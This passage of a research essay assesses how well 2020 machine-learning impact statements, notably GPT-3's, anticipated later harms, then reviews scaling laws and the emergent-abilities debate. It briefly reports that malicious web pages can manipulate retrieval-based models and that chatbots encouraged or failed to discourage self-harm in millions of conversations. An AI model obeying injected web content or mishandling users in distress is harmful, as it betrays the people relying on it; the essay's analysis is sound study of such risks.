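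Owen and Goldberg's trial with nanoscientists is more informative about ability, because the applicants wanted funding and so had a reason to take the task seriously. The funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, chose a call for research on capturing and using carbon dioxide with nanotechnology. According to the *Responsible innovation workshop summary* (2010), the call brought together nanoscience and geoengineering, two fields whose wider effects were very uncertain. Applicants had to list and assess the risks and say who would be responsible for them, according to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research.

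Most applicants listed the laboratory risks of making and handling nanoparticles, which they understood and knew how to control. None named a future effect on society, probably because they lacked the expertise, as their interviews suggest. But applicants might also hesitate to tell a funder that their project could do serious damage, and the list of risks would look the same in either case.

Other omissions are hard to blame on poor foresight. Of the 13 prominent music papers with an ethics statement, only two mentioned the risk of copyright infringement, although nearly half of the ISMIR statements with any substance did. In six of the 13, the authors said they had obtained their data legally, so at least some of them had probably thought about copyright. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of raising the subject, and 20 of the 25 papers had at least one author from industry.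 That explains the omission better than ignorance does, though the numbers are too small to prove it.

In 23 of the 54 security papers, the authors did not mention that someone might misuse their program for breaking into computers. They almost certainly thought of it, but may have found it too obvious to write down. Happe and Cito cannot exclude this because they judged only the text of the papers.

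Ethics reviews are a more direct test because they show what an outsider could add. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. One reviewer pointed out that racists could use voice-changing software to harass people. Another noted that a method for recognising individuals from a few of their decisions would interest marketers and the police. In a third case, one reviewer complained that the authors had largely ignored the possible harms of their work, while another considered the work very far from any application. The authors disputed the complaint but promised to discuss specific uses in social robotics and surveillance, so they could evidently name more possible harms than they had.

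Reviewers had picked out these papers because they could already see an ethical problem, so the reviews are a poor guide to papers whose harms are harder to see. Another 215 papers went through ethics review, but NeurIPS rejected them and their reviews are not public. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how many of the reviewers' concerns were new to the authors.

When statements omitted harms that an informed outsider could spot quickly, low effort and reluctance explain the omissions better than limits on foresight do. These studies don't show whether authors could have anticipated less obvious harms, because very few had the time, the training and a reason to look hard. The GPT-3 team is a rare exception. Ashurst and colleagues note that it included people whose main contribution to the paper was to analyse its ethical implications in detail.

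## Did the harms that followed match the ones named?

No published study appears to have checked the 2020 statements one by one against later events. Culhane and colleagues in 1987 and Buckley in 1991 attempted this for environmental impact statements, which predict the effects of projects such as dams and mines, by comparing old statements with what had happened since. Such an audit has to establish how many predictions are definite enough to test, and then how many of those proved accurate.

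Checking predictions against outcomes would be harder for machine learning than for a dam, which stays in one valley where someone can measure the river before and after. Other people build a published method into their products, and the law seldom requires anyone to report what goes wrong. Many of the predictions would also be untestable, because authors almost never gave a likelihood or a date.

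The closest evidence comes from comparing large collections of warnings with large collections of incidents. This can show where warnings and harms differ, but finding out whether a particular author was right requires reading individual statements.

### What developers warn about and what goes wrong

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers name with those that researchers name, and compares both with recorded harms.

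For the developers' views, Rao and colleagues used model cards, the short documents that people post alongside their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In July 2024 the site held 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14 per cent) had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the site's template unfilled. The 9,668 cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of a risk, many of them copied from other cards. For the researchers' views, they used the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For the harms, they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI systems that did harm or nearly did. It held 869 incidents in January 2025.

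GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the developers' warnings and sorted both the warnings and the incidents into seven categories. Its sorting matched a human's for 84 per cent of a sample of 50 warnings. Most of the developers' warnings fell into two categories. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 per cent of warnings and 27 per cent of incidents, while technical failures and limitations made up 37 per cent of warnings and 24 per cent of incidents. The table gives the other five categories.

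| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on two categories that account for about half of all incidents, which is a respectable result. Their main gap was malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up 15 per cent of incidents. Researchers did better on malicious use, but misinformation's share of the harms they named was less than half its share of incidents. They also wrote far more than developers about inequality, jobs and the environment. Few incidents involve these harms, but Rao and colleagues don't consider the researchers' concern misplaced,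 because such harms take years to appear and seldom make the news.

These percentages measure attention, not accuracy, since a developer who mentions fraud once in a list of 25 risks has still named it. Copying also distorts the figures, because a warning that one company wrote and a thousand others pasted counts every time it appears. The incidents cover all kinds of AI systems, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, whereas 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face work with language. Most importantly, many of the cards were written after the incidents. A developer writing in 2024 could have read about a fraud in the newspaper, so the comparison is only partly a test of foresight.

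The developers' wording is perhaps more revealing than their choice of subjects. One warning on the card for a text-to-video program was "outputs realistic faces". The same ability could have helped the fraudsters who used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. But the warning describes a feature, and readers would have to work out who might misuse it and against whom. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers neglect misuse because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. That explanation is difficult to accept for fraud, because some authors had listed several kinds of it in 2020.

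### What incident databases leave out

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers only systems that produce new text, images, sound or video, so its data are a better match for the best-known statements of 2020. It examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two of the researchers read every incident and recorded who suffered, what the harm was and what had gone wrong.

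Somebody had used the system maliciously in 198 of the incidents, or 40 per cent. In 86, the cause was how the developer had collected or used data, and in 56, the system had hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as facts. An incident could have more than one cause. Most of the victims had never used the system. They included people whose faces appeared in fake videos and companies deceived into paying money by an imitation of their chief executive. An author who considers only a system's users, a habit that Boyarskaya and colleagues noticed in the NeurIPS papers, will overlook most of the victims in this collection.

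Li and colleagues also had a category for "unanticipated use", in which a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system, but it contains only six incidents. The low count may not mean that developers foresaw most uses, because the coders relied only on public reports, which rarely include what a developer expected. Some of the 198 malicious uses may also have surprised the developers.

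Both databases suffer from reporting bias, so some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. The AI Incident Database depends on media coverage and on the people who submit reports. It had 962 incidents by March 2025, and a handful of contributors, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). Li and colleagues think that it over-represents sensational events that the public easily understands, such as faked videos of celebrities. It probably under-represents AI use that students and employees take care to hide. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they can hardly record harms that build up gradually, such as a decline in critical thinking.

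Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count depends on how readily people report a harm, how many people use the system, and how likely each use is to cause harm. Their example is conversations in which Americans sought help from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but that rise alone doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous, because reporting or use could also have grown.

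Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the number of such conversations from figures that OpenAI had published about its own users. The total rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60 per cent to about a third. These figures rest on some bold assumptions, including that all chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does, and under their method, the conclusion that the rate of harm was falling while use grew had a weight of only 59 per cent. Still, better assumptions would not close the gap between a dozen incidents and several million conversations. Few of those conversations would have led to an injury, and even fewer would have led to a news report.

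An entry in the databases can confirm that a predicted harm occurred, but a lack of entries doesn't show that the warning was wrong, particularly if the harm is slow, private or dull.

### Scoring the GPT-3 statement

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, has the longest statement of 2020. Its authors had a large team and outside advice, so the statement is close to the best that could have been written at the time.

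The scoring rules should come first, because readers who know what happened may be tempted to find it in any vague warning. The statement gets credit for a kind of harm only if it singled that harm out. Its warning that language models could assist "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text" earns no credit by itself because it covers almost everything. The statement gets credit for the way a harm comes about if it described who would do what, or why the model would make it easier. A prediction of likelihood can be a number or a ranking, and a prediction of timing can be a date, a period or an event to watch for. A later case counts even if it involved another company's model, since the warning was about the technology. A harm missing from the statement counts as an omission only if a model that writes text could cause it and later sources document it.

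Choosing this paper involves some hindsight, since GPT-3 became famous. That fame also makes it a better test than an obscure paper, because a method that nobody adopts is unlikely to do harm.

Brown and colleagues assessed misuse with a method from computer security, in which analysts list possible attacks, then consider who might carry them out and what they would gain. The team monitored online forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation, and found plenty of talk about misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019, but few experiments since then and no successes. The team also consulted professional threat analysts about well-funded groups, such as those working for governments. The analysts saw no sign that these groups had changed their methods.

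"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports tests of its model, GPT-3, for bias. Given the beginnings of sentences about 388 occupations, the model was more likely to continue with a word for a man than for a woman for 83 per cent of them. Five of the seven model sizes described black people in more negative words than any other racial group tested, and words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions.

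The table scores each named harm. Its last column gives a case or a count from Li and colleagues, not necessarily the earliest.

| Harm named | How it would come about | Likelihood or time | On record since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Bots post on social media while a person removes the nonsense | No figure; "not immediate" | Yes, though mostly with faked images, sound and video |
| Spam | Only that text becomes cheaper | No figure; "not immediate" | A close match: generated submissions overwhelmed several magazines, which closed their online forms |
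| Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) | Attackers' costs fall further | Lower costs "likely"; "not immediate" | Fraud is common, but the cases described mostly involve deepfakes |
| Abuse of legal and governmental processes | Only that text becomes cheaper | No figure; "not immediate" | A different harm: people brought false generated material to court without checking it |
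| Fraudulent academic essays | Only that text becomes cheaper | No figure; "not immediate" | Yes: students used AI to cheat |
| Inventing a false story to win a victim's trust | Only that text becomes cheaper | No figure; "not immediate" | Yes: fraudsters imitated company executives, using deepfakes |
| Stereotyped or demeaning text | The model repeats biases in its training data; no particular use described | Bias measured in the model; no forecast of harm | 25 incidents involving poor training data, a class that includes biased data |
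| Energy use | Training and running the model take a great deal of computing | Already happening | Three incidents involving the demand for resources |

The statement predicted the kinds of harm very well. Nearly everything on its list has at least a rough counterpart in the records, and it named cheating and fraud, which most developers on Hugging Face still neglected four years later. It was less successful at predicting how each harm would come about. For several kinds of misuse, its only explanation was that good writing had been expensive and would now be cheap. This was true, but it would not have helped a university or a magazine know what to prepare for.

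In some rows, the match is weaker than it looks. Much of the fraud and political deception in the later records involved faked voices and faces, which GPT-3 could not produce. Courts did receive a lot of unreliable text, but it came from people who had trusted a machine too much, whereas the GPT-3 paper had warned about people who wanted to abuse the legal system. A court that acted on this warning might have missed careless lawyers because it was looking for vexatious litigants.

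The judgement that misuse was "not immediate" is hard to fault but not very useful, since it is compatible with a danger that begins in one year or in ten. However, the authors said that a large improvement in reliability would change their minds. They explained that if a bot wrote sensible messages 99 per cent of the time and gibberish the rest, somebody would still have to read everything it wrote, which limited the size of the operation. They expected researchers to overcome this eventually. A reader could have tested each new model for reliability and taken the warning more seriously as the results improved. Under the rule, naming this development earns some credit for timing, and it is probably the most useful forecast in the statement.

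Expecting a numerical likelihood might have been unreasonable. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion of GPT-3 among researchers, who could not agree whether generated disinformation would be cheaper than paying people to write it. One participant doubted that the risk was large, since photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and the public had learned to be wary. The participants did agree that somebody should study the costs. Given their disagreement, any percentage would have been a rough guess, but later readers could still have scored it against what happened.

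The figures on energy have a similar weakness. Brown and colleagues calculated that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 could use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity, and described the model as surprisingly efficient once trained. But total use depends on how many pages people request, which they did not forecast. By December 2025, ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, according to data that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If each user had requested one page a week at GPT-3's rate, generating those pages would have used 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a week. Newer models use different amounts of energy, so this calculation only illustrates how small amounts add up across many users.

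### Harms missing from the GPT-3 statement

The most striking omission is the harm to people who ask a question in good faith and believe a convincing but false answer. Brown and colleagues listed misinformation as something that malicious people would spread, and they listed question answering among the model's benefits. Li and colleagues found hallucination in 56 incidents, and it was the most common cause of harm to the system's own users.

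This harm was foreseeable. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey published about a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper and almost a year before ChatGPT, warned of "material harm" from false information in fields such as medicine and law. The GPT-3 paper itself contained evidence of the problem in 2020. The model's best score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, was 71.2 per cent, so it answered more than a quarter of them wrongly. The paper treated this score as a measure of ability, and it was a good one for its time, but foreseeing the harm required only imagining that someone would rely on the answers.

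The statement also leaves out the people whose writing went into the model. GPT-3 learned largely from text that other people had posted online, but its makers did not discuss privacy or copyright among its broader impacts. Problems with the collection and use of data later appeared in 86 of the 499 incidents, and some of those affected sued developers. The team did not need to forecast to raise these issues, because it had already collected the data and described in an appendix how it had filtered them.

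Brown and colleagues also did not mention that language models could help people write code for cyberattacks, which the 2021 survey listed as a danger. They presented code completion only as a benefit, although their threat analysis did cover people who spread malware. They did not discuss jobs either, although other authors at the same conference did.

It was harder to foresee that chatbots would respond badly to people in despair. The paper's list of benefits includes help with grammar, search and stories for games, which suggests that the team imagined a tool for producing text, not one people would confide in. To foresee this harm, they would have had to picture a product that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week, often about their health. If they had described such a product, someone who worked with vulnerable people might have raised the possibility of harm, but it would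 have been unreasonable to expect a warning about its scale.

At least in their general form, these harms depended only on abilities that the authors knew GPT-3 had, not on surprises such as its sudden improvement at arithmetic. The authors did write that the impacts of such models were "numerous" and that they would focus on misuse and bias, so they may have thought of some of the missing harms and decided to leave them out. A reader of the published statement can't tell whether this happened, and would have been equally unprepared for those harms either way.

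### Two shorter statements from the same conference

Two other NeurIPS 2020 papers introduced methods that developers have since used very widely, and both included much shorter statements. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed that a technique called diffusion could produce high-quality images. During training, the researchers add noise to a picture in small steps until nothing of it remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Their models could produce images of faces and churches, but users could not request a picture of a particular person.

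Ho and colleagues warned that people could use generative models to make fake images of public figures, that better models might make fakes harder to detect, and that models would reproduce the biases in their training images. Fake images and videos of politicians later became a familiar kind of incident, although Li and colleagues do not record which of them came from diffusion models.

The remark about detection is a rare prediction that somebody later tested, though not on purpose. *Efficient Spatially Sparse Inference for Conditional GANs and Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a way to speed up image generators and reports how well a program that detects fakes did on the resulting images. On images from an older kind of generator, the detector's average precision was 97.2 per cent. On images from the diffusion model that Ho and colleagues had introduced, it was 56.6 per cent, which is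 not much better than guessing if half the images are real. The researchers attributed the difference to how the two kinds of model work, so a detector built for diffusion models might do better. Ho and colleagues had expected improvements in quality to cause the problem, but they had named a specific consequence, and a measurement supported it within three years.

Ho and colleagues' statement does not mention sexual images. Li and colleagues found many incidents in which people had made pornographic pictures of others without their knowledge. Whenever the software was known, it used an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, which relies on the same technique as Ho and colleagues' paper. A warning about public figures would not have led anyone to protect the private individuals among the victims. Face-swapped pornography had already been in the news for more than two years when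 Ho and colleagues wrote, so this harm would have met even Hecht and colleagues' modest threshold of significant media coverage.

The other paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), describes a system that searches a collection of documents such as Wikipedia for passages related to a question. A language model then uses those passages to write an answer. Many chatbots now search the web in much this way.

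"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" repeats the usual concerns about language models, including fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It says these apply to its own system "arguably to a lesser extent" than to GPT-2, which is a vague comparison of likelihoods. It also says that advanced language models might automate various jobs "in the coming decades". That counts as a time under the scoring rule, but nobody will be able to show that the prediction is wrong for many years.

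Only one of the downsides they named was specific to their method. They wrote that Wikipedia, or any other source, would probably never be completely accurate or free of bias. The problem that followed was often that the model misreported a source that was right. By the end of 2021, *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* warned in its impact statement that such systems "often hallucinate" or let irrelevant passages distract them, with serious risks in health care and politics. The 2020 paper had suggested, as a benefit, giving its system a medical index and asking it questions.

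Looking things up also exposed the model to attack. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a legal analysis, security researchers have shown that a malicious website can manipulate a model that reads it and change its later behavior. The 2020 paper warned about mistaken sources but did not mention sources written to deceive the system. There was a precedent in web search, where people had been writing pages to fool search engines for more than twenty years.

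## Why can a trained model behave in ways its makers did not expect?

The harms missing from the GPT-3 statement mostly depended on abilities the model's developers knew about. But developers don't always know what a large model can do, even after training it. As Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), developers can forecast a model's average error closely but still fail to predict how well it will do a particular task.

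### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and a program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Researchers measure the model's error by its loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. It is zero if that probability was 100%, and about 0.7 if it was 50%.

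Averaged over a large amount of text, the loss falls very regularly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, write the scaling law for a model's size in this form:

L(N) = (N / c)^α

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of earlier models. Since α is negative, every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same proportion. If α were −0.1, for example, the cut would be about a fifth. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

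Individual abilities don't follow the curve so neatly. Ganguli and colleagues describe how the GPT-3 models of 2020 performed on three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the largest to fail. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and the one with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

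The loss can hide such changes because it is an average over everything the model reads. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to a season's average weather, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Suppose the digits in sums make up one token in every 100,000. If a model goes from guessing among ten digits to getting every digit right, its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023, which is too little for anyone watching the average to notice that the model has learned to add.

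### Scores that give no credit for partial success

Some sudden improvements come from how researchers score answers. Under a threshold metric such as exact match, an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
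|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model makes three fewer mistakes per answer in the second row than in the first, yet its exact-match score stays low. By the last row it makes about two fewer still, and the score has risen from roughly one in nine to nine in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning, though they admit that a real model's errors are not independent.

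A short test makes the change look even sharper. In a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each token right half the time would have a 91 per cent chance of getting no full answer right. Researchers who saw that score of zero might conclude that the model had none of the ability, when it had a little.

GPT-3's scores on sums may have jumped partly because an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. If every answer had four digits and errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean that the models got about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of the digits right. That improvement is still large, but far less abrupt. The GPT-3 family also had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see how the score rose in between.

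### Sudden changes during training

A model can also change abruptly during training. The best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues named in 2022 after seeing it in small networks learning tasks such as arithmetic. The researchers train a network on some of the entries in a table of sums. It soon gets all of these right but fails on the entries it has not seen, which suggests that it has memorised the answers. Long after its training error has mostly stopped falling, it begins to get the unseen entries right as well.

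A developer who watched only the training error would have had no reason to expect this, and one who stopped early would have concluded that the network could not learn the rule. But small networks trained on artificial tasks are weak evidence about commercial models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Abramov and colleagues produced grokking with questions about real-world facts that take several steps to answer. They had to add to the set of facts to get this result, so it shows that grokking can happen outside arithmetic but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

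The mix of training data can have a threshold too. In another experiment that the survey describes, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web pages. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model memorised almost nothing from them, even after it had seen each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. A developer who slightly changed the mix might therefore add or remove a whole body of knowledge without meaning to, and would see little sign of it in the average loss.

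### Training runs that differ only by chance

Two models can behave differently even if their makers used the same design and data. Training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they rarely see how a model trained with another seed would behave.

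In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several sizes to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers with at most 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, performance could jump suddenly or rise steadily, depending on the seed.

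The most common score among the models jumped at a certain size. But the share of models that got at least 20 per cent of the sums right mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those successful models. On this account, the jump is real for any one model, which either can or cannot do the task, while the chance of getting a successful model changes slowly. The split between successful and unsuccessful models remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token, so exact match did not create the split.

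The researchers did find one abrupt change in the chance of success itself. Every model below a minimum size failed, and some just above it succeeded. This minimum was well below the size at which most models could do the task, so a developer who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated it.

Training examples can fit more than one rule, and a model may learn one its makers did not intend. In one experiment, small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. Zhao and colleagues then tested 80 models, identical except for the random seed, on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most of the larger models scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero. All of them had learned a rule that fitted their training examples,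 so nobody could have told from those examples which rule a given model would follow on the new sentences.

Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the evidence for larger models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues took copies of models from Qwen2.5, a published family of language models, replaced part of the top of each network with random values and retrained them. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the new data, copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. Some scored close to zero because they did not answer in the right format, and the others did at least as well as guessing. Almost all copies of a model three times as large did at least as well as guessing. Retraining part of a network may not reproduce all the variation of training from scratch, and these models are small by current standards.

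If larger models vary in the same way, an accurate description of the authors' model could be wrong about another model trained with their method. Authors can test only the models they trained, but readers may use the published method to train their own.

### Open-ended inputs and feedback

Developers choose a model's training text but not what people will ask it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token requests. Nearly all are gibberish, but tests can cover only a tiny part of the rest. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, a job that developers normally give to specialised programs. To their surprise, the models could do a simple version of this job with very little preparation, and larger models did it better.

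A product built for one purpose can still have most of the abilities of its underlying model. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, used a version of GPT-3 trained further for role-playing. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

A model's behavior also depends on how people prompt it. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets the model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. A researcher would have dismissed the technique after trying it on a small model, and would have underestimated a large model after testing it without the technique.

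Once people start using a system, its output can change the world that it responds to. Kolt and colleagues give such feedback as one reason to treat AI as a complex system. In their example, a program predicts house prices, buyers and sellers rely on the predictions, and this changes the prices used for the next predictions. Similarly, a recommendation program strengthens people's existing tastes when it suggests more of what they have already chosen.

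Models also affect each other. Developers gather training text from the web, a growing share of which comes from earlier models, and some of the people they hire to label data use a model to do the work. Errors and biases can then build up from one generation of models to the next. Training on large amounts of generated data has made models worse in some circumstances, although Kolt and colleagues note that it was central to developing models that reason step by step. A fault in one widely used model can also appear in many products at once, so failures that seem unrelated can have a single cause.

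Kolt and colleagues think it will probably be impossible to forecast the exact course of some of these interactions. That seems right, but an author may still be able to identify the feedback loop. For example, the makers of a program that predicts house prices could foresee that people will act on its predictions, even if the makers don't know how far prices will move as a result. Feedback casts more doubt on an author's estimate of how likely a harm is, or when it will happen, than on the author's ability to name the kind of harm.

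### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues named emergent abilities in 2022 and gave them their usual definition. Models below a certain size score about as well as guessing on a task that tests such an ability, and larger models score well above that. Their examples, from several families of models, include adding numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Berti and colleagues count 137 such abilities in the catalogue that came out of this work.

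A model's makers can misjudge how increasing its size will affect what it can do. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw a single example first, and its makers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing without the major design change they had recommended.

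Factors other than size also mattered, though. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and another model twice that size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better data and a better design. If so, a size threshold that is reliable for one family of models may not apply to another.

In the paper's three-sentence broader impact statement, Wei and colleagues name no harm, but they warn of "emergent risks" and refer readers to a section on them. That section covers bias, toxic text, false statements and the memorising of training data, and it lists "inadvertent deception" among the risks that future models might bring. By the four questions, they name several kinds of harm but give no dates, which their account of emergence would make very hard to predict.

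They also saw that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six tasks where scores rose suddenly, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to guessing. They still could not explain why the scores rose when they did or predict the model size at which it would happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this remark into a general objection. In their view, a model's chance of getting each token right usually improves smoothly, and researchers create the appearance of a leap by choosing a threshold metric and testing too few examples. They supported this in several ways:

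- They scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of tokens that someone would have to change to correct an answer. The sharp rise gave way to a steady improvement.
- They kept exact match but generated more test questions. The small models that had seemed to have no ability now did slightly better than chance.
- They looked at the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 per cent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no credit for coming close.
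- They made an "emergent" ability to order. A set of simple image-copying networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to improve suddenly when a copy counted only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

The last demonstration proves that a metric can produce a leap by itself, but not that metrics produced all the leaps other researchers have reported. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this in their paper and say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an interview with Stanford HAI, his university's institute for artificial intelligence, when he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

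Critics have questioned whether the smoother metrics measure the right thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 scores well on a metric that counts how many digits need correcting, because only one is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that on some of the new graphs, accuracy still jumps from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between one model size and the next, although a logarithmic scale makes the jump less obvious.

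Another reply is that some sudden improvements still appear under a smoother metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They repeatedly tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 tasks during training. On four of these tasks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved quickly. The pattern remained on two exams when Du and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which gives credit for coming close.

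These thresholds could make abilities easier to predict, because the loss is itself predictable. But nobody knows where a threshold is until a model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also kept the data and the design of their models the same. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models with matching loss performed very differently on material unlike their training data. A loss threshold is therefore probably a better guide for developers who keep the same data and model design than for those who change them.

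A much larger comparison suggests that performance improves gradually as models grow. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed how 1,186 published models performed on six tests and how 4,569 models performed on six harder ones. None of the 12 tests showed a sharp leap at a particular size. But the models differed in design, data and later training, so pooling them could hide leaps that occur at different sizes in different model families. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the average over many random seeds rose more smoothly than single runs.

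*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergent abilities as a contested idea. The evidence so far supports Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that threshold metrics account for many reported leaps, though some leaps remain, as their critics argue.

For an author trying to anticipate harm, the choice between exact match and partial credit depends on the harm. Schaeffer and colleagues come close to this point when they say that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about. A thief who has nine of a safe's ten digits right still can't open it, and a program meant to break into a computer may be useless until every step works. Exact match is the more realistic measure in such cases, and the harm may arrive suddenly even though the underlying skill has been improving steadily for years. Partial credit is a better measure for propaganda, because a slightly clumsy article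 can still persuade somebody.

A model that completes a ten-step task in 11 per cent of its attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If an attacker can fail without consequence and easily recognise success, the model becomes dangerous well before it looks reliable in a test.

### What emergence means in the study of complex systems

Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergence" long before language models existed, and they mean something else by it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain that a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas or liquid flows from a few overall quantities, without tracking individual molecules. The change to the simpler description need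 not be abrupt.

In this older sense, emergence makes a system easier to predict. By contrast, Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent partly by whether observers fail to predict it, and that depends on what they have measured and how. To meet the older standard, researchers would have to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability.

Krakauer and colleagues discuss one possible example, a small network called OthelloGPT. Its makers trained it only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and later found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in its size. But the evidence is incomplete, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose its moves.

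Krakauer and colleagues set a high standard for claims of emergence in language models because these models take in so much information from outside. Water molecules are simple and alike, and the patterns in flowing water come from their interactions. In a language model, by contrast, training adjusts each parameter separately to fit a vast amount of human writing. An ability that surprises the model's makers might already have been present in the text, in which case the model learned it in the ordinary way. Krakauer and colleagues add that a program may work only once its last piece is in place, so it can improve suddenly without any emergence.

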